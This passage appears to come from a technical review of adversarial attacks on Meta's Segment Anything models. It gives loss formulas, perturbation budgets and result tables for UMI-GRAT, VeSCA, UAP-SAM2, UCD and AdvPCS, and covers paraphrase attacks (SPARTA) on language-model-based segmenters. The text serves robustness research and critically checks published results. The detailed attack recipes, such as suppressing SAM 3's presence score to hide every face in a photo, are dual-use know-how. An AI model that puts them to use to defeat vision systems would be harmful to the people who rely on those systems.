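The medical model adapts ViT-B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It outlines organs in Synapse, a collection of 3,779 abdominal CT images. The shadow model adds small extra layers, called adapters, to ViT-H and marks shadows in photographs from the ISTD dataset. All attacks had a perturbation budget of 10/255 and used only the public SAM.

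For the scans, the Dice score is the overlap measure that SAM's Dice loss is based on, scaled so that 100 is a perfect match. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, so it rises when a mask extends into the wrong place. The balanced error rate for shadows averages the percentage of shadow pixels the model misses and the percentage of other pixels it wrongly marks as shadow.

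| Attack | Scans, Dice | Scans, Hausdorff | Shadows, balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 20.6 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary, with momentum | 40.8 | 64.4 | 4.3 |
| Same, with prepared start | 37.5 | 70.1 | 4.7 |
| Same, with gradient noise | 6.3 | 100.5 | 8.1 |
| UMI-GRAT (start and noise) | 5.2 | 111.9 | 12.5 |
| Best earlier method (BSR) | 25.7 | 94.5 | 5.2 |

On scans, the noise causes nearly all of the attack's effect, and the resource-intensive training on 20,000 pictures adds about one point. On shadows, both parts matter. The result for scans is alarming because the attacker needs only the scan from the hospital. But some masks probably remained. A Hausdorff distance can be computed only between two outlines, so the increase suggests that many organs received a mask in the wrong place.

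The shadow detection error rose almost ninefold, to 12.5, but a model that marked no shadows at all would score 50. At 12.5, the model missed at most a quarter of the shadow pixels, and fewer if it also marked some false ones. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, an attack that averages gradients from several nearby pictures, raised the error to 34. Combining it with random resizing lowered the error to 5.5, so adding another transfer technique doesn't always strengthen the attack.

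For camouflaged animals, Xia and colleagues tested a ViT-H model with adapters on three datasets. The structure measure compares the overall shape of the predicted and correct masks, with 1 for a perfect match. The mean absolute error is the average difference per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the structure measure first and the error second:

| Attack | COD10K | CAMO | CHAMELEON |
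|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.883, 0.025 | 0.847, 0.070 | 0.896, 0.033 |
| Ordinary, with momentum | 0.372, 0.214 | 0.331, 0.286 | 0.352, 0.250 |
| ILPD | 0.366, 0.245 | 0.310, 0.316 | 0.327, 0.287 |
| UMI-GRAT | 0.360, 0.248 | 0.329, 0.308 | 0.332, 0.293 |

Here the ordinary attack is almost as good as UMI-GRAT, and ILPD, which attacks the encoder's intermediate features, beats UMI-GRAT on CAMO. This fits the earlier measurements, which showed little lost transfer to recover. If an attack only emptied the masks, the error would equal the share of the picture that the animal covers. Camouflaged animals rarely fill a quarter of a picture, so the attacks must also have marked much of the background as animal.

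An attacker who knows nothing about the private model also has to guess which size of SAM it came from. Xia and colleagues tested transfer between the three public encoders with 500 pictures from SA-1B and SAM's automatic mode. The table gives the mIoU after the ordinary attack, followed by the mIoU after UMI-GRAT:

| Source | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 5.2%, 2.2% | 24.1%, 9.3% | 35.0%, 15.4% |
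| ViT-L | 21.1%, 23.1% | 4.0%, 2.4% | 25.1%, 28.7% |
| ViT-H | 29.4%, 25.3% | 24.7%, 18.1% | 6.5%, 2.3% |

The smallest encoder is the best source. With ViT-L as the source, UMI-GRAT transfers slightly worse than the ordinary attack, and it isn't clear why. The method does work on newer encoders when an attacker recomputes the perturbation. Wang and colleagues adapted it to SAM 3 as a universal perturbation, which lowered average precision from 59.4% to 21.8%, a larger drop than any other older attack they tried caused.

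### VeSCA: searching for a region of weakness

A perturbation may sit on a narrow peak of SAM's loss. If fine-tuning moves that peak slightly, the perturbation is no longer on it and does little harm. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025), Qin, Wang and colleagues therefore look for a large region of images that harm SAM, hoping it will overlap with the region that harms models fine-tuned from SAM.

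Their method, VeSCA, builds the region from simplices, the general form of triangles and tetrahedra. Each simplex here has four corners $x_0, \dots, x_3$, which are altered versions of the same picture, and it contains every weighted average of them:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{m=0}^{3} \omega_m x_m, \qquad \omega_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \omega_m = 1$$

For example, if the corners change a colour value by +10, +10, −6 and 0, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the new picture changes it by 5.8. An average can't exceed the largest change at a corner, so the whole region stays within the budget. With $f$ for SAM's encoder and $V$ for the simplex's volume, the attacker maximises

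$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), f(x))\big] + \lambda \log V$$

The first part is the average feature distance over random points in the simplex. The second rewards a large simplex, because otherwise all four corners could become the same picture. VeSCA builds four simplices and takes a random point from the region as the final picture.

VeSCA finds the first corner, which matters most, by pushing the picture's features away from their clean values and towards the average features of 40 photographs from SA-1B. This is similar to attacks that imitate a particular photograph, except that the target is a typical SA-1B photograph. The aim is to bring an unusual picture, such as a satellite image, back to the kind of input on which SAM's gradients are a better guide. The method then cuts copies of this corner into patches, rotates and rearranges the patches, and starts the other simplices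 from the results.

Qin and colleagues compared VeSCA with seven other attacks on five datasets. Two of the target models were new. SAM-Road traces roads in satellite images, and its score is recall, the share of the road network that it finds. Grounded SAM handles phrases as LangSAM does, with a box from a detector, and its score is mean average precision. For shadows a higher score means a stronger attack, and in the other columns a lower one does:

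| Attack | Shadows, balanced error | CAMO, structure | CHAMELEON, structure | Roads, recall | Grounded SAM, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.847 | 0.896 | 67.9% | 51.3% |
| Attack-SAM | 1.4 | 0.658 | 0.615 | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| UMI-GRAT | 12.0 | 0.335 | 0.322 | 23.0% | 32.8% |
| VeSCA | 13.2 | 0.316 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 28.9% |

VeSCA is the strongest attack on all seven measures, with relative gains over the next best attack that range from 1.2% to 12.7% and average about 6%. The paper's headline improvement of 12.7% is the largest of these gains and refers to a drop in road recall from 23.0% to 20.0%, or three percentage points. The comparison also provides a check on UMI-GRAT, whose shadow error here is close to the 12.5 that Xia and colleagues reported.

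Most of VeSCA's strength on shadows doesn't seem to come from its search for a region. BSR, the block-shuffling attack, reached an error of 5.0 by itself and 6.0 when combined with that search. Adding a correction for unusual pictures, the pull towards the 40 photographs, raised the error to 11.5. Replacing this correction with UMI-GRAT's, a pattern made from 20,000 pictures, gave 10.8. Both corrections raised the error far more than the search did, and the one that used only 40 photographs did slightly better.

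Attack-SAM transfers worst, probably because it attacks masks through SAM's own decoder, which most of these models have replaced. The other attacks target the encoder, and retraining it doesn't seem to give much protection. The road model is one of those whose developers retrained every encoder weight, yet its recall still fell by 70%. Grounded SAM lost only 44% of its precision, perhaps because its detector supplies boxes, which are harder to attack than clicks. This comparison is rough because recall and precision are different measures.

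### From single pictures to SAM 2's memory

When an attack spoils one frame of a video, SAM 2 can still use its memory of earlier frames and the user's prompt, which it stores and reuses. *Vanish into Thin Air* gives an example in which SAM 2 still outlined the object in an attacked frame from the middle of a video. Disturbing the earlier frames too, which also corrupted the memory, made the mask noticeably worse.

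The paper attributes the weakness of older attacks on SAM 2 mainly to this memory and to the guidance of the stored prompt. Its own scores suggest that memory is only a small part of the explanation. The team recomputed the older attacks on SAM2-T, the smallest SAM 2, as universal perturbations with a budget of 10/255. They then tried them on three video datasets and on single frames sampled from the same datasets, where no memory comes into play. The table shows the mIoU for attacks computed with random clicks:

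| Attack | YouTube, video | DAVIS, video | MOSE, video | YouTube, frames | DAVIS, frames | MOSE, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 64.4% | 62.3% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 55.5% | 63.9% |
| DarkSAM | 67.5% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 64.4% | 53.0% | 64.4% |
| UAPGD | 42.6% | 53.6% | 50.8% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 61.8% |
| VOSPGD | 60.9% | 54.2% | 63.5% | 50.1% | 48.6% | 53.5% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.0% | 42.5% | 33.7% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 50.1% |

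SAM 2 averaged more than 76% on clean pictures and videos. Attack-SAM and DarkSAM did about as badly on single frames as on videos, so memory is probably not its main protection. Their poor results more likely come from SAM 2's new image encoder or larger training set, along with the random prompts, which are harder for attacks designed around particular clicks. UAPGD, a general universal attack from research on classifiers, did better than DarkSAM on all six datasets.

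### Attacking within and between frames

UAP-SAM2, the paper's own attack, uses three losses to train its universal pattern, with 256 random prompts spread across each frame. Of the prompt counts tested between 8 and 512, 256 worked best.

Two of them work within a frame. One pushes the object's pixels towards being classified as background and gives extra weight to undecided pixels, whose logits are near zero. The other moves the frame's features away from their clean values and towards those of frames from other videos. The method stabilises the clean features by averaging them over several randomly altered copies of the frame.

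The third loss works between frames. With $E$ for the image encoder and $\tilde{x}_i$ for the $i$-th attacked frame, the attacker tries to lower

$$\cos\big(E(\tilde{x}_{i+1}),\, E(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Neighbouring frames normally have similar features, and SAM 2 relies on this when it compares a frame with its memory. If the similarity falls, the memory becomes unreliable. The published formula has a minus sign in front of the cosine, so minimising it along with the first loss would make neighbouring frames more alike, the opposite of what the paper describes. A reimplementation should follow the description rather than the formula.

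In *SAM Meets UAP*, a universal pattern worked by drowning out the photograph's own features, which should make attacked frames resemble one another. UAP-SAM2 instead has to find a fixed pattern that exaggerates the small differences between frames. The team reports that similarity to both the neighbouring frames and the first frame falls progressively over a video, and calls this an avalanche effect.

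UAP-SAM2 is the strongest attack in the table, but the title *Vanish into Thin Air* overstates its effect. On video, SAM2-T kept about half its normal overlap, and SAM2.1-T, the updated version of the same size, still had an average mIoU of 49%. Later tests of the attack on SAM 3 gave conflicting results.

Most of UAP-SAM2's improvement more likely comes from attacking the encoder, which SAM 2 uses for both single images and video, than from the loss between frames. In the table, the attack's average lead over the best competing attack is about 11 points on video and 9 on single frames. The paper's ablation found that every loss contributes, but an attack that worked mainly by confusing the memory should have a much larger lead on video.

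Gebremedhin and colleagues criticise the loss between frames because it compares only the encoder's features of neighbouring frames and ignores the history that builds up in memory. Their attack runs the model through a series of frames while computing the perturbation. They find SAM 2 especially vulnerable when an attacker alters only the prompted first frame, and report that the damage lasts throughout the video.

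That seems to contradict *Vanish into Thin Air*, which found that a DarkSAM perturbation computed on the first frame did little harm, even at 32/255 and with the same pattern added to all later frames. Both results can be true if SAM 2's memory simply preserves what it stored from the first frame. DarkSAM probably failed to spoil the first mask, so SAM 2 stored the right object, whereas an attack that does spoil the mask leaves SAM 2 with a bad reference for the rest of the video.

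### Does the damage reach clean frames?

To isolate the effect of memory, an experimenter can attack the beginning of a video and score only the clean frames that follow. Wang and colleagues did this with SAM 3. They took the universal pattern that their attack, UCD, had learned from still pictures and phrases, and added it to the first frames of 15-frame clips without any further training. The test covered 50 videos and 200 pairs of videos and phrases. Mask average precision on the remaining frames was:

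| Attacked frames | Clean frames scored | No attack | After attack | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.5% | 43.5% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.3% | 43.0% | 5.3 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.9% | 43.6% | 10.4 |

The encoder processes the scored frames without any perturbation, so the loss must come from what SAM 3 carries over from earlier frames. This loss is the clearest evidence that memory can spread the damage of an attack, though the spread is limited for a pattern that wasn't designed for video. Attacking one frame removes about 8% of the normal precision and attacking 14 removes about 19%, whereas the same pattern removes two thirds on the still pictures to which it is added. SAM 3 may recover because its detector can search for the phrase again in each clean frame. The figure for 14 attacked frames is less certain than the others because it is based on only one frame per clip.

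An attacker who can alter every frame doesn't need the model's memory to spread the attack, because every frame the encoder processes contains the adversarial pattern. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, a universal pattern lowered SAM 3's mIoU for phrase prompts from 70.2% to 4.6% on video and from 78.4% to 4.0% on still images from the same dataset. The attack also included a loss for the link between frames.

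## What changes when the prompt is a phrase?

A click marks an object's location, so SAM 3 only has to find the object's edges. A phrase such as "yellow school bus" doesn't guarantee that the picture contains one, so the model also has to estimate how likely it is that one is there. This gives an attacker a second way to remove a mask. If the attack lowers that estimate far enough, the mask disappears even if the outline is still perfect.

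### One score that every mask depends on

Given a phrase, SAM 3's detector proposes 200 candidates by default. Each has an outline, a mask and a logit $\ell_i$. The detector also computes a single presence logit $p$ for the whole picture. With $\sigma$ for the function that turns a logit into a probability, the final score of candidate $i$ is

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i) \cdot \sigma(p)$$

The first factor is the probability that the candidate matches the phrase, assuming the picture contains what the phrase describes, and the second is the presence score. Carion and colleagues count only candidates with a final score above 0.5, because applications typically use a similar cut-off.

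Suppose that a picture shows three buses, and an attack lowers the presence score without changing anything else:

| Candidate | Own probability | Final score, presence 0.95 | Final score, presence 0.75 | Final score, presence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Bus B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Bus C | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

At a presence score of 0.75 only bus C disappears, and at 0.3 all three do. No mask can survive a presence score below 0.5, because a candidate's own probability can't exceed 1. In the first SAM, an attacker had to push every positive pixel logit of a mask below zero, whereas here lowering the presence score alone can remove every bus in the picture. That would suit someone who wants to hide all the faces in a photograph, but not someone who wants to hide one pedestrian in a crowd.

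Meta's team separated the two factors because they depend on different information. Recognising a bus may require context from the whole picture, while outlining it is a local task. During training, the candidates' own scores count only on pictures that contain the named thing, so the model isn't trained to lower them when it is absent and relies on the presence score instead.

*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) shows how much SAM 3's output depends on the presence score even without an attack. On seven tasks that go beyond ordinary object categories, the model returned an answer for only 35.9% of the concepts that were present. Fixing the presence score at 1 raised that to 90.5%, which shows that SAM 3 had usually found a candidate and then discarded it. But the share of absent concepts that the model correctly declined fell from 99.6% to 22.4%. This drop suggests an attack in the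 opposite direction. If a perturbation could raise the presence score, SAM 3 might outline things that aren't there. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but don't study it.

Switching off the presence score is therefore a poor remedy in a model trained to rely on it. Training a model without one lowers performance much less. In a comparison by Carion and colleagues, it reduced SAM 3's main benchmark score from 52.2 to 50.7. Developers can also correct the presence score without changing the raw masks. *TAG* (2026) compares three such corrections for SAM 3.

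### The four parts of UCD

Wang and colleagues published Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) in August 2026. It trains one universal perturbation on 100 pictures, each with up to four phrases that name something in it. The attacker minimises

$$J = 0.5\,L_{\text{score}} + 0.15\,L_{\text{area}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{Dice}} - D_{\text{feat}}$$

$L_{\text{score}}$ takes the ten highest final scores and penalises any amount by which they exceed a set margin. Since a final score is a product, the attack can lower either factor, and the gradients determine which one it pushes harder:

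$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \ell_i} = s_i\,(1-\sigma(\ell_i)), \qquad \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial p} = s_i\,(1-\sigma(p))$$

For bus A, the attack's gradient is 0.086 on the candidate's own logit and 0.043 on the presence logit, so with a single bus the candidate's gradient is twice as large. With ten equally confident buses, the gradients on the presence logit sum to 0.43, which is five times the gradient on any one candidate's logit.

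The next two terms are a backup for candidates that stay above the cut-off. $L_{\text{area}}$ is the average share of the picture that the three highest-scoring masks cover, so minimising it shrinks them. It has little effect on small objects, since the mask of a bus that covers 1% of the picture adds only 0.0005 to the loss. $L_{\text{Dice}}$ measures how much the same masks overlap the clean ones, and a mask that still fits the bus perfectly adds about 0.17, whatever its size. Because this term compares each mask with the clean mask it overlaps most, moving the mask of bus A onto bus B does not reduce it, though that move would be a success for an attack like DistractAttack.

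$D_{\text{feat}}$ is the squared distance between the attacked and clean image features, divided by the squared size of the clean ones. The minus sign means the attacker maximises it. These features don't depend on the phrase, so damage to them can affect phrases the attacker never tried. When Wang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, removing this one weakened the attack the most.

### An older attack comes close

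Wang and colleagues tested UCD at 8/255 on five datasets, with 100 pictures from each. They repeated the random choice of pictures three times and averaged the results. They also turned six older attacks into universal perturbations and trained them on the same pictures. The mask average precision (AP) was:

| Dataset | Clean | DarkSAM | UMI-GRAT | UCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 65.7% | 65.4% | 24.0% | 18.7% |
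| LVIS | 64.0% | 62.4% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| RefCOCO | 57.3% | 57.5% | 19.1% | 13.8% |
| PhraseCut | 34.3% | 35.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| OpenImages | 75.9% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 21.2% |
| Average | 59.4% | 59.5% | 21.8% | 18.7% |

UCD cuts SAM 3's precision by about two thirds, even on RefCOCO, PhraseCut and OpenImages. None of its training images came from these datasets, so it isn't just fitted to its training data.

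But UMI-GRAT, a 2024 attack designed for models fine-tuned from the first SAM, achieves 93% of the same drop. It attacks the image encoder without using phrases or presence scores. On LVIS and PhraseCut, its results are within about a point of UCD's. Differences that small may be noise, since DarkSAM appears to improve SAM 3 by 1.4 points on PhraseCut. SAM 3's main weakness thus seems to be one its predecessors also had, which is that a small perturbation can distort the image encoder's features.

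DarkSAM's failure is harder to explain. It attacks masks and not scores, but empty masks would have lowered the precision even with perfect scores, so the adapted perturbation evidently changed neither the masks nor the scores. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* also found DarkSAM weak on SAM 3. At 10/255, it lowered the average mIoU across phrases, clicks and boxes only from 81.7% to 74.3% on still images and from 77.7% to 73.7% on video. But DarkSAM did much more damage to SAM 3 in the video tests by Shen, Liu and Ding, so its failure here may be partly due to how the teams adapted and trained it.

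### Is the presence score the weak point?

Wang and colleagues present the presence score as a new target for attackers, but attacking it alone achieved almost nothing:

| Version of UCD | AP after the attack |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 18.7% |
| Targets only the presence score | 57.3% |
| Targets only the candidates' own scores | 37.5% |
| Trains on a grid of 64 clicks instead of phrases | 26.4% |
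| Trains on one phrase per picture | 46.0% |
| Trains on four phrases, shuffled between pictures | 27.7% |

One possible reason is that the presence score is often close to 1. At a score of 0.99, the factor $1-\sigma(p)$ in its gradient is only 0.01, so the pictures with the highest scores, which need the largest change, contribute the least to the gradient. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the two weaker versions include the mask and feature terms. The version that targets both scores presumably does, since its result is exactly the same as the full attack's. If the weaker versions don't, the drop from 57.3% to 18.7% reflects the addition of those terms as well as the second score.

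The last two rows are difficult to reconcile. Shuffled phrases mostly name things that aren't in the picture, so their scores should already be low, leaving the attack little to suppress. Yet they worked much better than one correct phrase, even though the feature term is the same. Random variation in training may be part of the answer. UCD makes only 200 updates, and at its learning rate of 0.03 a single update can move a colour value by roughly 7.7/255, nearly the whole budget. With such coarse training, a second run could produce quite a different perturbation. The three repetitions changed the test pictures, but the paper doesn't report retraining the perturbation.

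The effect of the budget is much larger than these uncertainties. AP is still 56.7% at 4/255, then falls to 18.7% at 8/255 and 5.8% at 16/255. The cut-off could help explain the sudden drop, because lowering a final score from 0.86 to 0.55 leaves the mask in place, while a slightly larger reduction removes it. But Croce and Hein's universal perturbation also had little effect on the first SAM at small budgets, and that model has no presence score, so the cut-off can't be the whole explanation.

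### How independent is SAM 3.1?

Wang and colleagues tested the same perturbation on images given to SAM 3.1, without computing any gradients on that model, and AP fell from 45.8% to 13.7%. They call this black-box transfer, which accurately describes what the attacker knew, but SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 are closely related. Meta describes SAM 3.1 as SAM 3 plus a shared memory for tracking several objects together. Ultralytics, a company that packages vision models for developers, calls it a new SAM 3 checkpoint, meaning a new set of weights for the same model.

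SAM 3.1 kept 30% of its clean precision and SAM 3 kept 32%, so the perturbation lost no strength when transferred to SAM 3.1. Perturbations moved between the first SAM's three encoders usually lost much of their effect. The SAM 3.1 result is therefore good evidence that an attack can survive a minor update, but only weak evidence for transfer to a new encoder.

SAM 3.1's clean score is also odd, because an update aimed at video shouldn't lower the score on still pictures by 14 points. On RefCOCO, clean AP fell even further, from 57.3% to 32.9%. Yet on the two datasets that also include phrases for absent things, SAM 3.1 did slightly better than SAM 3 on Meta's measure, which combines mask quality with the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers. Wang and colleagues report using the same settings for both models and don't discuss the difference.

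### AdvPCS: training on the most stubborn prompts

A month after UCD, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* presented AdvPCS, which aims to make one perturbation work for phrases, clicks and boxes. Before attacking a picture, it looks for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. A language model writes several alternative phrases with similar meanings. The method also tries clicks towards the left, centre and right of the object, and boxes at the default size and enlarged by 15% and 30%. It keeps the prompt of each type with the highest detection score. If "bus" scores 0.4 under the current perturbation and "yellow school bus" scores 0.8, the next update works on the second phrase.

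The attack then lowers both factors of the final score. With $r$ for the presence logit, $z$ for the candidates' logits, and $t$, $p$ and $b$ for phrase (text), click (point) and box, the losses for one frame are

$$J_{\text{global}} = \sum_{j \in \{t,p,b\}} \|r^j - \tau\|^2, \qquad J_{\text{local}} = \|z^t - \tau\|^2 + \|z^p - \tau\|^2 + 5\,\|z^b - \tau\|^2$$

The target $\tau$ is −4.6, the logit for a probability of 1%. If both factors reached it, the final score would be 0.0001. These losses work on logits, so their gradients are largest where the model is most confident. A presence score of 0.99, for example, has a logit of +4.6, which is 9.2 above the target, so the gradient is large there, whereas UCD's is small.

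A third loss keeps the damage equal across the three types of prompt by averaging the squared differences between their probabilities. Suppose the attack has lowered the probability to 0.05 for the phrase and 0.10 for the click, but it is still 0.70 for the box. The loss is then about 0.26, and it falls to about 0.002 if the probability for the box also drops to 0.10. The loss would be zero if all three probabilities were 0.9, so it helps an attacker only in combination with the losses that push the probabilities down.

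For video, a final loss compares how the model's memory changes from frame to frame in the attacked and clean versions. The memory includes the stored features and the object pointer, a short vector that summarises the tracked object. If the clean memory changes by (3, 4) between two frames, an attacked change of (3, 4) gives a cosine similarity of 1, while a change of (−4, 3) gives 0. Minimising this similarity makes the attacked memory change in a different direction from the clean memory. UAP-SAM2 compares only neighbouring attacked frames.

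### Results by prompt and by model

AdvPCS used a budget of 10/255 and trained only on SA-CO, the dataset that Meta built for SAM 3. Its headline result, the fall in mIoU from 78.4% to 4.0% for phrases on still images, is an average over three models. The third, EfficientSAM3, is a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM family. The separate results are more informative. In this table, the phrase scores come from SA-CO, and the others are averages over frames from YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE:

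| Model | Phrase, clean | Phrase, attacked | Click, clean | Click, attacked | Box, clean | Box, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 87.5% | 0.1% | 73.8% | 0.4% | 87.6% | 5.4% |
| SAM 3.1 | 72.7% | 0.6% | 46.3% | 1.6% | 85.0% | 15.5% |
| EfficientSAM3 | 75.1% | 11.2% | 49.1% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 55.7% |

The attack removes almost all of SAM 3's masks, but EfficientSAM3 keeps about 70% of its normal overlap for clicks and 83% for boxes. The averages don't show this difference.

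The meaning of the EfficientSAM3 result depends on whether the team computed a new perturbation for each model. The paper doesn't state this, but the team probably did, because the paper reports transfer between models as a separate experiment. In that case, EfficientSAM3 resisted an attacker with full access to it fairly well. If all the results came from one perturbation computed on SAM 3, they would show only that the attack transfers badly to a different encoder.

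Part of the difference between phrases and other prompts may come from the data, because AdvPCS tested phrases only on the dataset it was trained on, but tested clicks and boxes on unfamiliar ones. AdvPCS also trained for much longer than UCD, with 22,500 updates (fifteen passes over 1,500 frames) compared with UCD's 200. The longer training and larger budget could explain much of why AdvPCS leaves almost nothing of the masks while UCD leaves a third.

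### Why lowering the presence score may not help against boxes

Box prompts were the hardest to attack on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, even though the loss gave them extra weight. A box contains extra information, but the design of SAM 3 may also help explain the result. When a user clicks on a single object or draws a box around it in one frame, Carion and colleagues set the presence score to 1, because the user has already indicated that the object is there. An attack therefore can't affect the mask by lowering the presence score, and has to work through the image features or the mask itself.

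SAM 3 can also treat a box as an example and look for everything similar, and in that mode the presence score applies. The AdvPCS paper describes presence logits for clicks and boxes but doesn't specify which mode its tests used. Either way, the presence score can't explain the whole pattern. Clicks bypass it, as boxes do in the other mode, and their masks still disappeared almost completely on SAM 3.

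Boxes are also not always the most robust prompts. On video, EfficientSAM3 had a clean mIoU of about 50% with either clicks or boxes. The attack reduced it to 25% with clicks and 19% with boxes.

The paper does not test AdvPCS on SAM or SAM 2, and warns that it may not work on them because the attack targets the prediction that a named concept is present. This doubt is reasonable for the first SAM, which has no such output. SAM 2 does predict whether a tracked object is visible in a frame, so an attacker could try to adapt the loss to that prediction.

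### Imagining other words while attacking the picture

Someone who alters a photograph can't know how a stranger will describe what is in it. The same man might be called "the man on the left", "striped shirt" or "guy holding a cup". Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MBA*, studied this problem on three models that find one object from a description. EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2 add a language component to SAM and SAM 2, while DMMI isn't based on SAM.

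Their attack runs two opposing optimisations. With $E$ for the numerical representation of a description, called its embedding, it solves

$$\min_{\delta} \max_{\eta} L\big(f(x+\delta,\, E+\eta),\, \text{empty mask}\big)$$

The attacker optimizes the image perturbation $\delta$ to empty the mask and the text perturbation $\eta$ to restore it. For the SAM-based models, $L$ is the ClipMSE loss from Attack-SAM. The shifted embedding stands in for wordings the attacker didn't think of. The attacker discards it afterwards, and the user's actual words never change. AdvPCS uses real phrases for the same purpose, which is more limited, but a person could type each one.

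Chen and colleagues optimised each picture with one description per object and tested it with the others, about four times as many. They counted an attack as successful if the mask had less than 30% of the correct mask's area. On 750 RefCOCO pictures, with a budget of 16/255, the success rates were:

| Attack | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 | DMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, computed with clicks | 5.4% | 0.8% | not applicable |
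| One description per picture | 36.6% | 16.0% | 43.1% |
| Several descriptions | 81.7% | 26.4% | 66.0% |
| Several descriptions, shifted embeddings (MBA) | 84.1% | 34.6% | 71.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from using several descriptions. Shifting the embeddings adds two to eight points, and even that gain is uncertain. Chen and colleagues give each picture ten steps and update the embedding every tenth step, so at most one update can affect the picture. Update intervals of 10, 15 and 20 should therefore be equivalent, yet success on EVF-SAM varied between 82.0% and 84.0%. Unless those tests ran for more steps, the interval doesn't explain this variation, which is about as large as the gain from shifting the embeddings on that model. The perturbation budget is also twice the usual one, and in their test of different budgets, halving it to 8/255 cut MBA's success rate from 63% to 31%.

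EVF-SAM2's resistance to attack more likely comes from SAM 2's new image encoder than from its memory of earlier frames. The paper credits the memory, but a single image has no earlier frames.

### Changing only the words

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) changes the wording of the request and leaves the image untouched. It attacks LISA, LISA++ and GSVA, which combine a language model with a segmentation model and answer indirect questions, such as what a girl in a photograph might be using to eat her dessert. The attacker looks for a paraphrase that means the same to a person but produces a worse mask.

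Words have no small, continuous changes like those of pixels, so the method works on a numerical version of the sentence. A text autoencoder called SONAR turns the question into a vector and can turn nearby vectors back into sentences. At each step, the attack samples several vectors around the current one, decodes them, and gives the resulting questions to the target model. Each earns a reward of

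$$R = -\text{IoU}(\text{new mask},\, \text{correct mask})$$

If three paraphrases give IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, a reinforcement learning algorithm moves the centre of the search towards the third. A penalty on the distance from the original vector is meant to preserve the meaning. The attacker needs the model's masks and the correct mask, but no gradients.

A paraphrase can also lower the IoU by asking for something else, so the results depend on filtering those out. Zinkovich and colleagues required the top score from a language model acting as judge, unchanged capitalisation and final punctuation, and a minimum similarity of meaning. They then counted a success whenever the IoU fell by at least 10% of its original value. On 300 questions from LLMSeg-40k, the success rates were:

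| Target | Plain paraphrase by a language model | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, 7 billion parameters | 25.1% | 42.4% |
| LISA, 13 billion parameters | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| LISA++ | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| GSVA | 23.1% | 44.5% |

This is a much weaker standard of success than mask removal, since a drop in IoU from 0.80 to 0.72 is enough. When the team compared the filter with human judgements on 310 sentence pairs, only 67% of the paraphrases it accepted were valid. The true success rates may be even lower than that figure implies, because the attack keeps the accepted paraphrase that lowers IoU the most, and a question with a different meaning is likely to lower it more than a faithful one.

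Rewording the prompt can't protect a photograph, because the stranger who segments it chooses the words. Rewording matters more where software passes instructions from one model to another, or where people phrase things differently. Even the plain paraphrases made the masks noticeably worse in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Zinkovich and colleagues didn't test SAM 3, which accepts only short noun phrases. These leave less room for rewording than a full question. For longer requests, Carion and colleagues combine SAM 3 with a language model that turns the request into noun phrases and checks the resulting masks. A paraphrase attack on that system could work by causing the language model to produce the wrong noun phrases, even if SAM 3 correctly outlined what those phrases described.

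## Why do published results disagree?

In 2026, two teams tested UAP-SAM2, the universal attack designed for SAM 2, on SAM 3. One found that it hardly worked, and the other ranked it second out of six attacks. Results on the first SAM conflict just as badly. Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams measured success, and part from how well they reproduced other teams' attacks.

### Attack-SAM: 10% or 68%?

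Zhang and colleagues attacked 400 clicks at once, tried a new click, and found that an mIoU of 0.10 remained. Lu and colleagues used the same attack as a rival to UAD and measured 68.1%. In the same test, the feature attack TAP left 63.5%, although Croce and Hein had reached 7.3% with a similar attack. All these attacks had a budget of 8/255 and worked on one picture at a time, so none needed training images. The tests differed in almost everything else:

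| | Attack-SAM test | Croce–Hein test | UAD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mask | SAM's own clean mask | Hand-drawn outline | Mask from SA-1B |
| Masks tested | Whatever a random click selects | Largest region of each class (589 in 100 images) | Every mask (98,875 in 1,000 images) |
| Prompts per mask | One click | One central click | Five random clicks, three boxes |
| Encoder | Not stated | ViT-H | ViT-B |
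| Steps | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| mIoU before the attack | 100% | 59.9% | Not stated |
| mIoU after the attack | 10% | 7.3% | 68.1% (Attack-SAM), 63.5% (TAP) |

The reference mask explains little of the first conflict. SAM itself drew the masks in SA-1B, so its clean masks should match them fairly well. Zhou and colleagues, also using ViT-B, measured an overlap of 77.2% for clicks and 89.4% for boxes on clean SA-1B images. With five clicks for every three boxes, the average is about 82%. By this estimate, Attack-SAM removed a sixth of the overlap in the UAD test and nine tenths in its own test.

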